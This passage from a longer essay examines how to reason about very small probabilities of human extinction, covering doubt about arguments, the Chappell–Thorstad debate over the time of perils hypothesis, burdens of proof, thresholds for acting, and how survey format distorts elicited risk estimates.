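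More arguments can lower the floor. Mangano and Steven Giddings had three, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the harmlessness of those made by cosmic rays would be reassuring. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and they failed independently, all three would fail one time in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the chance that all three fail is probably higher.

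### The risk that remains if the argument fails

The formula yields a high floor only if the disaster is reasonably likely once the argument has failed. Ord and colleagues call this probability the hardest term to estimate, and the formula doesn't help with estimating it. If the other numbers stay as in the first example, the total depends on it as follows.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
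|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, doubt makes no difference. The number in the first column is roughly the credence someone would have if nobody had made the argument, so it is a kind of prior, and people can disagree about it as widely as about any other prior.

An event can remain very unlikely even if the model is wrong, as lotteries show. Suppose a woman works out that her ticket has a 1 in 300 million chance of the jackpot, and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has misread the rules. Her doubt doesn't raise her chance of winning to 1 in a million, because on any plausible reading of the rules there are very few jackpots and a great many tickets. Ord and colleagues accept this kind of example, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery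 if we couldn't correctly predict probabilities below 1 in a million.

How an argument fails also matters. If 99% of the possible flaws are slips that leave the risk at 1 in 10 million, and 1% are failures of basic theory that leave it at 1 in 100, the average risk given a flaw is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the theory failures. Rates of retraction and dosing error mostly measure slips, so they are a poor guide to the most important part of the calculation, which is how often a well-tested theory turns out to be wrong in a way that makes a catastrophe far more likely.

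Experience won't settle it either. A year in which a collider runs safely is almost exactly as probable if the risk is 1 in a million as if it is 1 in a billion, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1.

### Chappell's argument from high stakes

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, extends the idea from single arguments to whole models of the future, and from probabilities to expected value. He assumes that nobody knows enough about the future to rely on one model, so a reasonable person spreads credence over several. An action's expected value is then its average value across the models, weighted by credence. If a model with 1% credence implies enormous stakes, the expected stakes stay enormous even if every other model puts them low. The only exception he allows is for a model with inverted stakes, where the same action does enough harm to offset the first model's benefit.

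That step is arithmetic, but the argument also needs at least one model that has such stakes and deserves more than negligible credence. Chappell's main candidate is the time of perils hypothesis. He concludes that a critic who wants to show that the stakes are low has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false.

On Thorstad's figures, when the risk is 20% per century, a 10% proportional cut is worth 0.1 centuries if the risk stays constant, and 160 centuries if it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Someone who gives the fall 1% credence and constant risk 99% should value the cut at 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value under constant risk. At a credence of 1 in 1,600 the value only doubles, and at 1 in a million it hardly changes. How small a credence must be to be negligible depends on the stakes, and it would have to be far smaller for someone who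 expects a safe future to include settling the galaxy.

Chappell thinks several critics have made a mistake he later named the "best model fallacy": they decide which model is most likely to be true and then calculate expected value as if it were certain. His main example is Thorstad's paper on the time of perils hypothesis. In the abstract, Thorstad says the hypothesis is probably false and concludes that pessimism may tell against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. But a hypothesis that is probably false could still have a 10% chance of being true. Chappell finds the same mistake in an argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that assumes a single constant risk. Greaves and Tarsney report that some people who favour long-term projects think the best ones beat the alternatives by 10 to 1 or less, and others by 10,000 to 1 or more. The fallacy may explain some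 of this disagreement, and Chappell wonders how many of the low figures come from people giving their best guess instead of an average over models.

Thorstad replied that he deliberately leaves his credences out of academic papers, because readers' priors differ and referees would object to numbers he hadn't fully defended. He called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive so that readers could decide for themselves how badly those arguments fared. David Mathers, who took part in the exchange, reread the paper and agreed that it doesn't clearly make Chappell's point, though he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood it. I think the criticism of the wording succeeds, but the larger question is still open.

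According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Thorstad finds the arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing. A reader can't tell from that whether to give the hypothesis a probability of 10% or 1 in a trillion.

### The naming game and shedding zeroes

Thorstad takes up that question in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. His first objection is that anyone can invent high-stakes claims, a practice he calls the naming game. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and critics answered that some other god might punish believers. Thorstad's own example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He thinks the sensible response is to reject the claim as wildly implausible rather than invent a pleasant future to balance it, and he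 would happily give it a probability below 10^-100.

He thinks most detailed claims about the distant future deserve tiny probabilities, because countless such claims are incompatible with each other, so they can't all be likely. The time of perils hypothesis combines several claims about how high the risk is, how far it falls and how long it stays low, and he sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000.

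Chappell replied that his exception for inverted stakes already covers the naming game, and that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. Mathers argued that they are less credible because they are far more specific, whereas risk could fall in many ways, and because hardly anyone wants the carols, while people want to avoid disasters and will probably keep working to prevent them. This seems right as far as it goes. The probabilities of incompatible futures can add up to no more than 1, but a broad claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the detailed futures that fit it.

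A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, raised a different objection, that believers in a long, safe future need tiny probabilities too, since they must think extinction in some later century almost impossible. He withdrew it after noticing that the risk can fall quite gently, in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century, and still give a future of infinite expected length. But the expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 7 in the next, 1 in 8 in the one after and so on, the expected future over the next billion years is only about 72 centuries, compared with 5 if the risk stays at 1 in 6. Such a gentle decline gives astronomical stakes only if later centuries are also worth far more than this one.

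Thorstad's other objection is that defenders may have to appeal to doubt more than once. He uses a strategy he calls shedding zeroes, raising a series of challenges to long-term projects, each meant to remove some orders of magnitude from their estimated value. A defender can answer any one challenge by saying that it has a 1% chance of being wrong, but each such answer divides the value by a hundred. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of future lives, AI spending is about 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. After one such answer it is 40 times as cost-effective as bednets, and after two it is less than half as cost-effective.

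Larger estimates can remain large after many more such discounts. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a future of 10^52 people, so cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. Multiplying by 1% for each of a dozen doubts would still leave 10,000 lives, but this relies on probabilities so small that many people would refuse to act on them. The discounts multiply in this way only if the doubts are independent. If the worlds where risk falls are mostly those where humanity settles other planets, anyone who has already discounted for the chance that risk doesn't fall needs a much smaller discount for the chance that humanity doesn't settle other planets.

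Chappell complained that Thorstad's essay misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the right number is negligible. His own credence is higher than that, but he accepts that reasonable people start from different priors. The two therefore disagree about who has to argue for what.

### Grilo's objection

Both sides so far assume that averting extinction gives humanity a real chance of the enormous future. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, denies this. When a project reduces the risk of extinction soon, he expects nearly all the probability it removes from the worst futures to move to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where humanity dies out a little later. He compares this to a pen that disappears from your desk, which is much more likely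 to be elsewhere in your home than on Mars.

The largest futures matter little if the increase in a future's probability shrinks as its value grows. In Grilo's illustration, the change in probability falls as e^-v, where v is the number of lives. At his estimate of 1.4 × 10^52 future lives, the change is so small that writing it out would take more than 10^51 decimal places.

The result here comes entirely from the exponential, which depends on the unit. Counting in single lives implies that an action is vastly less likely to save a thousand people than to save one, which is false of many ordinary public health programmes. Counting in units of 10^52 lives gives a factor of about a quarter. Grilo needs only the weaker claim that a gain ten times as large is always less than a tenth as likely. That might be true, but it needs evidence, and his main evidence is that nobody has measured an intervention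 whose effects lasted more than a few centuries.

Owen Cotton-Barratt answered with a counterexample. Suppose a new danger has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise changes nothing. Removing it raises the expected value of the future by 1%, however large that value is. Medical care at birth is similar, since it takes up a tiny part of a life and can add decades. Grilo accepted the first example but thought removing such a danger would be practically impossible, because risks become harder to reduce as the stakes grow. Cotton-Barratt replied that this is a reasonable starting assumption but too weak to justify confidence, especially because we are bad at measuring long-term effects of any kind.

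In a later exchange, Chappell objected that rapid decay is again only one model, and that even 99% credence in it would not make the expected stakes low. He conceded that he reasons much as Grilo does about Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. In that case, he lets the probability of the reward shrink in proportion to its size. But he finds the stakes of extinction far more credible than the stranger's promise, and said he had little to add for someone who didn't.

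### Why an effect on risk has no floor

A probability can't be negative, which is why doubt tends to push a tiny one up. An effect on risk can be. The same formula applies to the expected effect:

expected effect = effect if the model is sound × P(sound) + expected effect if it is unsound × P(unsound)

The last term can now be positive, zero or negative. Suppose a model puts a project's effect at 1 in 10 billion and has a 1% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the project changes extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, but we don't know in which direction.

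| Chance that the project reduces risk, if the model is wrong | Expected reduction in risk, in units of 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|
| 60% | 201 |
| 51% | 21 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 49% | −19 |
| 40% | −199 |

At exactly 50%, doubt about the model leaves the expected effect almost unchanged. A shift of one percentage point in one direction makes the expected effect about twenty times larger than the model's figure, and the same shift in the other direction turns it into a harm of about the same size.

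Ord and colleagues come close to this point when they ask whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it would destroy the world. But with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses are equal. The difference between the two probabilities is then zero, even though each may have a floor. The collider was different because physicists could describe how switching it on might cause a disaster, and had no comparable explanation of how leaving it off might cause one.

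Many projects meant to reduce extinction risk, such as asteroid deflection, could plausibly increase it too. Doubt about whether AI is safe may well raise the estimate of the baseline risk, but it isn't evidence that a particular grant would lower that risk. A floor under the baseline risk implies a floor under the grant's effect only for someone already confident that the grant removes some positive share of the risk.

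The value at stake can also be either positive or negative. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that preventing extinction makes both a long, happy future and a long, miserable one more likely.

A commenter called TFD raised a version of this objection with Chappell, arguing that a small chance of a huge benefit is one term in a sum, and the other terms might outweigh it even if none of them is an equal and opposite chance of harm. Chappell replied that his claim was about the high stakes considered alone, and that other high stakes might still cancel them. His reply is consistent, but a funder has to decide based on the net figure.

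In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. His clearest case is nuclear war, which few people would say is as likely to help the distant future as to harm it. The principle is plausible for saving lives, where the short-run benefit is visible. It helps less with a research grant whose visible results are some papers and a few salaries, because the dispute is over whether the research lowers extinction risk.

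Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written at length on the limits of such forecasts, rejects even a small presumption in favour of doing good. He argues that we are unaware of so many possible consequences that an action's expected value is at best a wide range. If two actions both range from −10 to +10, improving one of them by 1 gives it a range of −9 to +11, but there is still no fact about which is better, so a small presumption would not settle the choice.

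Another critic imagined an "Anti-Richard", who considers everything Richard Chappell has considered and concludes that starting a nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. The critic asked why anyone should trust one of them over the other. Chappell replied that no procedure could answer this, and that one can ask the same about any philosophical belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past. He thinks people have to judge which of the claims themselves are more credible.

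## Who bears the burden of proof

When people disagree about how credible a claim is, they often say that the burden of proof lies with the other side, meaning that the other side loses unless it can support its position. In disputes about extinction risk, both camps say this, often meaning different things by it.

The phrase comes from the courts. According to Cargile (1997), in *On the Burden of Proof*, it originally referred to something a judge decided: the court would accept some claims as true, and the judge could make one party prove the others. Arguments about extinction have no judge, and people now use the phrase for at least four things:

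- a duty to give reasons in a discussion
- a rule about who loses if nobody shows anything, as in a trial
- a low prior that evidence has to overcome
- a threshold for acting, meaning how probable a claim must be before it is worth doing something about

A person can carry one of these burdens and not another. Suppose a biologist asks a foundation for $10 million for a project to make engineered pandemics less likely. The foundation funds her only if a majority of the board votes for her, so she loses if nobody makes a case. Nine out of ten such projects fail and her evidence does not set hers apart, so she hasn't overcome the low prior either. But the board would value success at $200 million, so the grant is worthwhile if the probability of success is above 5%. Hers is 10%, which clears the threshold for acting. Then a board member declares that the project is certain to fail. He owes the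 meeting a reason, because she has presented evidence and he has presented none. The biologist therefore still bears the burden in the vote and against the prior, but not in the decision or the discussion.

Courts can't leave a case undecided, so they need a rule about who loses when the evidence is thin. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* describes trials as a way for societies to resolve disagreements over anything from a drunken fist fight to the results of an election. A funder is in much the same position as a court, since putting off a grant is a way of refusing it, but a forecaster can report a probability of 3% without making a decision. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), a conference paper, reports doubts about whether the legal model fits everyday conversation at all, and most arguments about extinction risk are closer to a conversation than to a trial.

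### Whether burdens should be uneven

Dare and Kingsbury (2008) think the burden of proof belongs on one side of an argument much less often than people suppose. Textbooks on critical thinking tend to assume that one side must prove its case or lose by default. But if the only aim is to find the truth, everyone should match their credence to the evidence, so someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.1% need equally good grounds. A criminal trial can treat the two sides differently because it has other aims, such as not punishing the innocent.

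Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013) argue in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* that everyone who holds a view needs to have enough evidence for it and can't pass that requirement to an opponent, but that the burden of providing evidence can be uneven. Who has to provide it depends on what would move the discussion forward. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to prove it, but someone who denies it has to say why. This unevenness saves time. An astronomer who says that asteroids are very unlikely to kill everyone this century can wait for her critic to give reasons for disagreeing, although she still needs to have evidence for her claim.

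The difference came up in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues. One commenter pointed out that nobody had built an AI with general human abilities, no technology had been deadly enough to kill everyone, and no supply chain had run without people. The commenter concluded that the burden of proof was on the worried group because they were predicting a departure from this record, and that this might be why they relied on long theoretical arguments. Another commenter agreed with the explanation but questioned whether the group should be believed. This "is not a sporting contest", the second commenter replied, in which a side does well by making a good attempt at a harder case, and positions that are hard to argue for are usually less likely to be true.

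The philosopher Bill Lycan holds that anyone who calls something impossible owes an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious. This rule would apply to someone who said that AI could not possibly cause extinction, but hardly any sceptic says that. Even Claire, a participant in the 2023 study, put the probability at 1 in a billion rather than zero.

It is also unclear what someone who rejects a presumption must then provide. Bodlović, in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, asks whether it is an argument, an explanation or something more general. Suppose the presumption is that humanity will carry on as before. Both camps can usually describe a way in which it might not, but showing that this is likely is far harder, and a sceptic who demands it is asking for more than an explanation.

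### Rules based on wording and on probability

Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden according to the form of a claim, people's degree of belief in it, or the consequences. He thinks philosophy needs such rules to resolve many of its classic issues, but he argues that none of these helps. Extinction is a good test case because people have applied all three kinds of rule to it.

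The rule based on form puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the positive claim. "Some humans will be alive in 2100" is positive and "no humans will be alive in 2100" is negative, so the optimist would have to prove that we will survive. But if the pessimist says instead that AI will kill everyone, he is making the positive claim and the burden moves to him, even though his view hasn't changed.

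Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, defend burdens of proof but reject this rule too. They point out that anyone can turn a positive claim into a negative one, and they give the example of Holocaust denial. Historians make the positive claim that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, but the burden is now on those who deny it, because historians have already produced the evidence.

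Pigliucci and Boudry prefer a rule based on probability, which puts the burden on whoever holds the initially less plausible view. They recognize that if everyone may use a personal prior, a ufologist impressed by thousands of sightings can put the burden on the astronomers. They therefore want priors to come from shared background knowledge, which in practice means the consensus of the relevant experts.

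This works for asteroids, where astronomers broadly agree about the risk. For AI, it isn't clear who the relevant experts are. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried group were all specialists, and their final median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The sceptical group were mostly superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and their final median was 0.12%. Pigliucci and Boudry exclude ufologists by counting only people whose expertise the rest of science already recognises. No such group exists for extinction by AI, and skill at short-range forecasting is a different qualification from knowledge of machine learning.

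Pigliucci and Boudry suggest in a footnote that where the experts are silent, the burden of proof arguably rests on whoever makes a new or interesting claim. The two groups in the study disagreed about who that was because each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

Their comments show that each side's starting point felt like common sense to its own members, who expected the other side to argue for any departure from it. Teshi, from the worried group, called losing control "the default thing to expect" from an AI much more capable than humans. Gus, a sceptic, thought such a system might have the motives people attributed to it, but that "we have no reason to assume" them. He put the chance that it would seek our extinction at 15%, and thought some other sceptics would find that high.

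Likelihood ratios measure each side's burden of proof. Suppose everyone starts from 0.05%, the figure that humanity's long record of survival suggests. To reach 20%, someone needs evidence that is about 500 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. To reach 0.1%, someone needs evidence that is only twice as probable. Now suppose everyone starts from 33%, based on what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The person at 20% needs evidence that is twice as probable if the catastrophe is *not* coming, and the person at 0.1% needs evidence that is about 500 times as probable. The burdens swap almost exactly, so the choice of reference class determines who bears the heavier one.

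The rule also doesn't help when people disagree about a number. If one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 0.001%, their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but both think extinction is unlikely. A rule that puts the burden on whoever believes the less probable thing therefore applies to neither of them.

This does not refute Pigliucci and Boudry, who write about disputes with pseudoscience, where they say burdens of proof are relatively clear-cut. They also describe how a burden can shift. Climate scientists once had to persuade reasonable doubters that humans were warming the planet, but by 2013 the evidence was so strong that the burden had moved to the doubters. Sinnott-Armstrong's criticism is strongest where no shared body of knowledge exists yet, as with most extinction risks.

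Even if nobody can say who bears the burden of proof on extinction in general, people can still bear it for particular claims. Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish the burden for a whole dispute from the burdens for particular steps in it, a distinction they borrow from Henry Prakken, who works on legal argument. A critic who says that climate scientists invent results to keep their funding has to support that accusation, whoever bears the burden on climate change itself. Similarly, someone who claims that a safety project would mostly help a weapons programme can reasonably be asked for evidence.

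### The precautionary principle

The other common way to assign a burden of proof is by the consequences of being wrong. Pigliucci and Boudry call this kind of burden prudential, and think it appropriate where one sort of mistake is much worse than the other. A smoke alarm should go off too often rather than too rarely, whereas a court should err toward acquittal. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

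The precautionary principle, the best-known rule of this kind, says that when people suspect a new policy or action of being harmful, those who believe it is harmless must make the case. The principle fits the particle colliders well because only switching them on, not leaving them off, could plausibly have led to disaster, so it was reasonable to ask physicists for a safety argument.

The principle is harder to apply to AI. It seems to require a company to show that a more powerful system is safe before training it. But a law against training such systems is also a new policy, and someone could suspect that it would move the work to less careful countries or delay defences against engineered pandemics. If the company can't show that training is harmless and the law's supporters can't show that the ban is harmless, the principle rules out both. Since one of the two has to happen, the principle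 can't be used to choose between them.

Treating the status quo as the safe option doesn't help either, because extinction is possible under it too. Suppose an asteroid deflection system would remove Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 15 billion risk of extinction but could also be misused, as Ord fears. Building the system raises the overall risk if the chance that such misuse causes extinction is 1 in a billion, but lowers it if that chance is 1 in 100 billion. To find out which course is riskier, someone has to estimate both risks, and after that a burden of proof has no further use.

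Pigliucci and Boudry warn that the principle can paralyse public policy if people ignore prior probabilities. Before worrying that mobile phones cause cancer, for example, we should ask how plausible it is that such low-energy radiation could. The estimates of harm can also be a problem. Pascal's argument for believing in God assumes that wrongly disbelieving leads to eternal punishment, but Pigliucci and Boudry point out that this punishment comes from a particular theology, whose truth is itself in dispute.

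Arguments from the size of the future have a similar flaw. Everyone agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive now, so basing the burden of proof on their deaths doesn't assume anything in dispute. But extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives only if humanity would otherwise survive for a very long time. Someone who uses those lives to put the burden on a sceptic such as Thorstad assumes part of what he disputes.

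### Thorstad's two premises and Chappell's reply

Thorstad thinks the burden lies with people who make strong claims about the distant future. In the Reflective Altruism post that describes the naming game, he makes the case with two premises, which he applies to the time of perils hypothesis and to claims that AI and engineered pandemics pose a large near-term risk that we can do something about:

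- **Antecedent Implausibility:** the claim is not very plausible before anyone has argued for it.
- **Insufficient Evidence:** nobody has offered enough evidence to support it.

The first premise gives the claim a low prior, and the second means existing arguments shouldn't move anyone far from that prior. Thorstad objects to defenders who skip both steps and assign the claim a probability such as 1%, a practice he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. He thinks a strong claim about the long-term future should get a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who wants a higher one has to argue for it.

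His main support for Antecedent Implausibility is that many things must be true together. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates of value make four claims: extinction risk is 10% to 20% this century, it falls within a few centuries, it falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and it then stays low for a million or a billion years. If each claim has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 10,000. At 1% each it is 1 in 100 million, and at 50% each it is about 6%. The number of claims alone therefore doesn't make the probability trivial. The probability also depends on how the claims are related, since a civilisation that had cut its risk 10,000-fold would presumably be better than ours at keeping it low.

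The two premises are less independent than they look. Suppose the existing arguments are ten times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A reader who starts at 1 in a million ends at about 1 in 100,000 and will say that the evidence is insufficient. A reader who starts at 1% ends at about 9% and may find the same evidence sufficient. They agree about how strong the arguments are, so nearly all of their disagreement is about Antecedent Implausibility.

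Chappell disputes that premise in his reply. Reasonable people start from different priors, he says, so nobody can treat their own as justified by default and an opponent's as unjustified until the opponent argues for them at length. He calls this "just stacking the deck." He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions very strong, such as the apparent assumption that humans could not possibly settle other star systems in the next two thousand years. He also points out that people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. In his view, anyone on either side who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument.

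This is hard to fault as an account of who should speak next in a discussion, but it has a problem as an account of what to believe. If no prior is the default, it is difficult to say what the ufologist has done wrong, and Chappell doesn't think that every prior is reasonable. On this particular question, he also refers readers to the researcher Carl Shulman's case for expecting civilisation to become stable if it survives the next few centuries. Given an argument of that sort, the two sides can discuss whether it is any good, which is what Thorstad was asking for.

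Grilo, in the same discussion, worries instead that people assign modest-looking probabilities without checking what they imply. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the second, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% correctly choose the second power and 20% choose each of the others, the average exponent is about 45. Even a weight of only 3.3% on each wrong answer gives an average of about 9. Physicists can dismiss the 200th power because they have overwhelming evidence against it. The children have none, so they have no grounds for giving it a weight of 1 in a billion. Grilo concludes that they have no idea how to weight the answers, and he thinks people who guess at the weights of models of the future may be in the same position.

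### Writing probabilities in millionths

A sceptic who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 1 in a million chance is 99.9999% confident that it is false. This sounds arrogant to many people, who feel that nobody should go much beyond 99% on such a question without an exceptionally good argument.

AGB, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, devised a test for that feeling. If we normally wrote probabilities in millionths instead of hundredths, 99% would be 990,000, and it is hard to see why anyone would start being cautious at that number. AGB suspected that the same people would instead warn against going above 999,999. But 999,999 millionths is odds of 999,999 to 1, about 10,000 times the 99 to 1 odds of 99%. If changing the units moves the supposed limit that far, the limit was probably never based on evidence about the future.

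The test shows that no particular level of confidence is suspicious merely because it is close to certainty. AGB also gave examples of future events in the natural world whose probabilities fall far outside the range from 0.01% to 99.99%. But the test is equally a problem for anyone who offers 1% as a modest minimum, because 1% is 10,000 millionths, which doesn't look like a small concession to an opponent. Expressing the probability in millionths doesn't settle whether the right number for the time of perils hypothesis is 10,000 millionths or one millionth, and both sides still need a reason for their number.

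Like tobycrisford, AGB argued that believers in a long future need extreme confidence too. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving a million years is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. For that chance to reach 1%, the chance of surviving an average century has to be about 99.95%. So a person must be extremely confident either that humanity won't last a million years or that it will get through a typical century.

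The best answer, which AGB considered, is that survival in one century is correlated with survival in others. Someone with a 1% credence that nearly all the danger will soon end permanently can assign about a 1% chance to a million-year future without being especially confident about the next century. They still need extreme confidence in survival, but only conditional on the danger having ended, in which case something has happened to justify it.

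People also disagree about which view is the strange one. Before encountering effective altruism, AGB would have given humanity less than a 50% chance of reaching 2150 and less than a 10% chance of reaching the year 3000, and did not think this was unusual among people who take climate change seriously. AGB therefore found the optimism of people who expect a long future "very jarring" and thought they were the ones who needed to explain themselves.

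### The threshold for acting

Many decisions don't require anyone to settle what to believe. If an action has a probability p of producing a benefit B and costs C, its expected benefit is p × B, and it is worth taking when this exceeds the cost:

act if p > C ÷ B

The threshold for working on a risk can be far below 50%. Dickens (2025), in *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*, objects to the argument that because AI probably isn't dangerous, nobody should work on making it safe. He says that almost everyone who does this work thinks AI has less than a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that they do it because a smaller chance is enough to make the work worthwhile.

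Similarly, a sceptic in the 2023 study said that policy should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. The formula shows when this is right. Suppose $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. At a baseline of 1%, the spending lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, and at 25%, by 1 in 400. With 4.8 billion lives at stake, a reduction of 1 in 19,200 would save as many expected lives as spending the money on bednets at $4,000 a life. Both reductions are larger than that, so the 25-fold disagreement makes no difference to this decision.

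The disagreement between the two groups' medians does change the decision. If the same $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, and we treat the catastrophe as extinction, the project lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 500 on the worried group's median and by about 1 in 83,000 on the sceptics'. With 8 billion lives at stake, the project must lower it by at least 1 in 32,000 to match bednets, so the worried group should fund the project and the sceptics should buy bednets.

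The share of the dispute that the formula resolves depends on where the threshold falls among people's estimates. Suppose five people estimate the effect of $1 billion on extinction risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each of the ten possible pairs disagrees by at least a factor of ten.

| Lives at stake | Effect needed to match bednets | People who should fund it | Pairs who agree on the decision |
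|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 400 million | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

The last row appears to solve the problem completely only for people who accept the figure of 100 trillion lives. Anyone who doubts that figure will use a different threshold, so the disagreement shifts from p to B. If only present people count, six of the ten pairs still disagree about what to do.

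The formula also assumes that the project can't cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If it has a probability q of doing so, the condition becomes p − q > C ÷ B. Someone who thinks q is larger than p should refuse to fund the project however many lives are at stake, so a lower threshold doesn't settle a dispute about whether a project helps or harms. A funder who can afford only one of several projects that meet the condition still has to know which has the largest effect.

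Some writers want to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however large the benefit. Reflective Altruism lists three proposed cut-offs: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill's bound for $1 billion of spending on AI safety is 1 in 100,000, which is at Condorcet's limit and ten times Borel's. They argue that acting on such odds is not fanatical, since people wear a helmet or a seat belt against a 1 in a million risk of dying. But a single donor's $10,000 share of that spending has an effect of 1 in 10 billion, far below Borel's limit and far above Monton's. Borel's cut-off therefore makes the spending worthless when each donor decides alone, even though it is worth considering when society decides on it as a whole.

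## How tiny probabilities are elicited, and what distorts them

Borel's cut-off of 1 in a million is usable only if we can tell whether someone's credence is above or below it. Few people have such a number ready, so a researcher has to elicit it with a question. Elicitation can change a very small probability by far more than most arguments would.

Rounding is the simplest problem. A person who thinks in whole percentages and believes a risk has a 1 in 2,000 chance can answer 1%, which is twenty times too high, or 0%, which makes any project to reduce the risk look worthless.

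People also tend to give high answers when asked about rare things. When the polling company YouGov asked people how large various groups are, the median guess was 12% for transgender people and 19% for households with an income over $500,000, though the true figure for each is about 1%. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, Navarro (2025) calls this result a parlour trick of a kind that worked reliably on undergraduates. Someone who has no idea how large a group is may sensibly avoid extreme answers, so an answer of 12% can reflect ignorance more than a belief that the figure is 12%. A stated 5% risk of extinction might have the same explanation.

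Asking about a tiny probability may also distort how people judge it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, note that people overweight a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise underweight or ignore it.

### A survey with two answer formats

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey alongside a 2022 tournament on extinction risk. Its research director describes the survey in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100, and their answers were in the same range as those of superforecasters and experts. It then went back to the same pool of people with a different form, where they had to fill in the X in "1 in X". This form listed ten known probabilities as examples,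 including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A difference this large can reverse a funding decision. If $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, spending it that way is easily better than buying bednets when the risk is 5%, but bednets are tens of thousands of times better when the risk is 1 in 15 million.

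It is hard to say which answer is closer to what these people believed, because the second form changed both the scale and the examples. Someone who had never thought about probabilities below 1% might have learned from the examples how small a probability can be. But she might also have picked a number near the bottom of the list to show that she wasn't worried. When the institute later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely", and the list determined which number they gave.

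People can also state a high number when they mean "unlikely". Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

Estimates can shift a lot even without such a change of form. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes surveys in which Spencer Greenberg asked workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk about extinction within 50 years. The median was 1 in 10 million in his initial survey and as high as 1 in 100 in one of three replications. In that replication, 39% of people still answered below 1 in 10,000. The median is unstable when answers are spread this widely. If another 12% of the sample had answered below 1 in 10,000, it would have fallen at least a hundredfold.

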